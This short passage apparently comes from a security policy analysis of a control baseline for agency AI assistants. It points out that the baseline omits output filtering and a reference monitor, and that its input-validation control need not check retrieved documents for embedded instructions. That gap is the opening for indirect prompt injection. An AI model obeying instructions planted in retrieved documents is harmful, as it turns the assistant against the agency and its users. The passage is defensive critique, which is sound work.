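The baseline does not include the catalogue's controls for output filtering or for a reference monitor, the component that Anderson's panel proposed in 1972. An agency could therefore meet the whole baseline with an assistant that has no check on its answers. It could also meet the input validation control with software that checks the length and format of what a user types but does not check retrieved documents for instructions.
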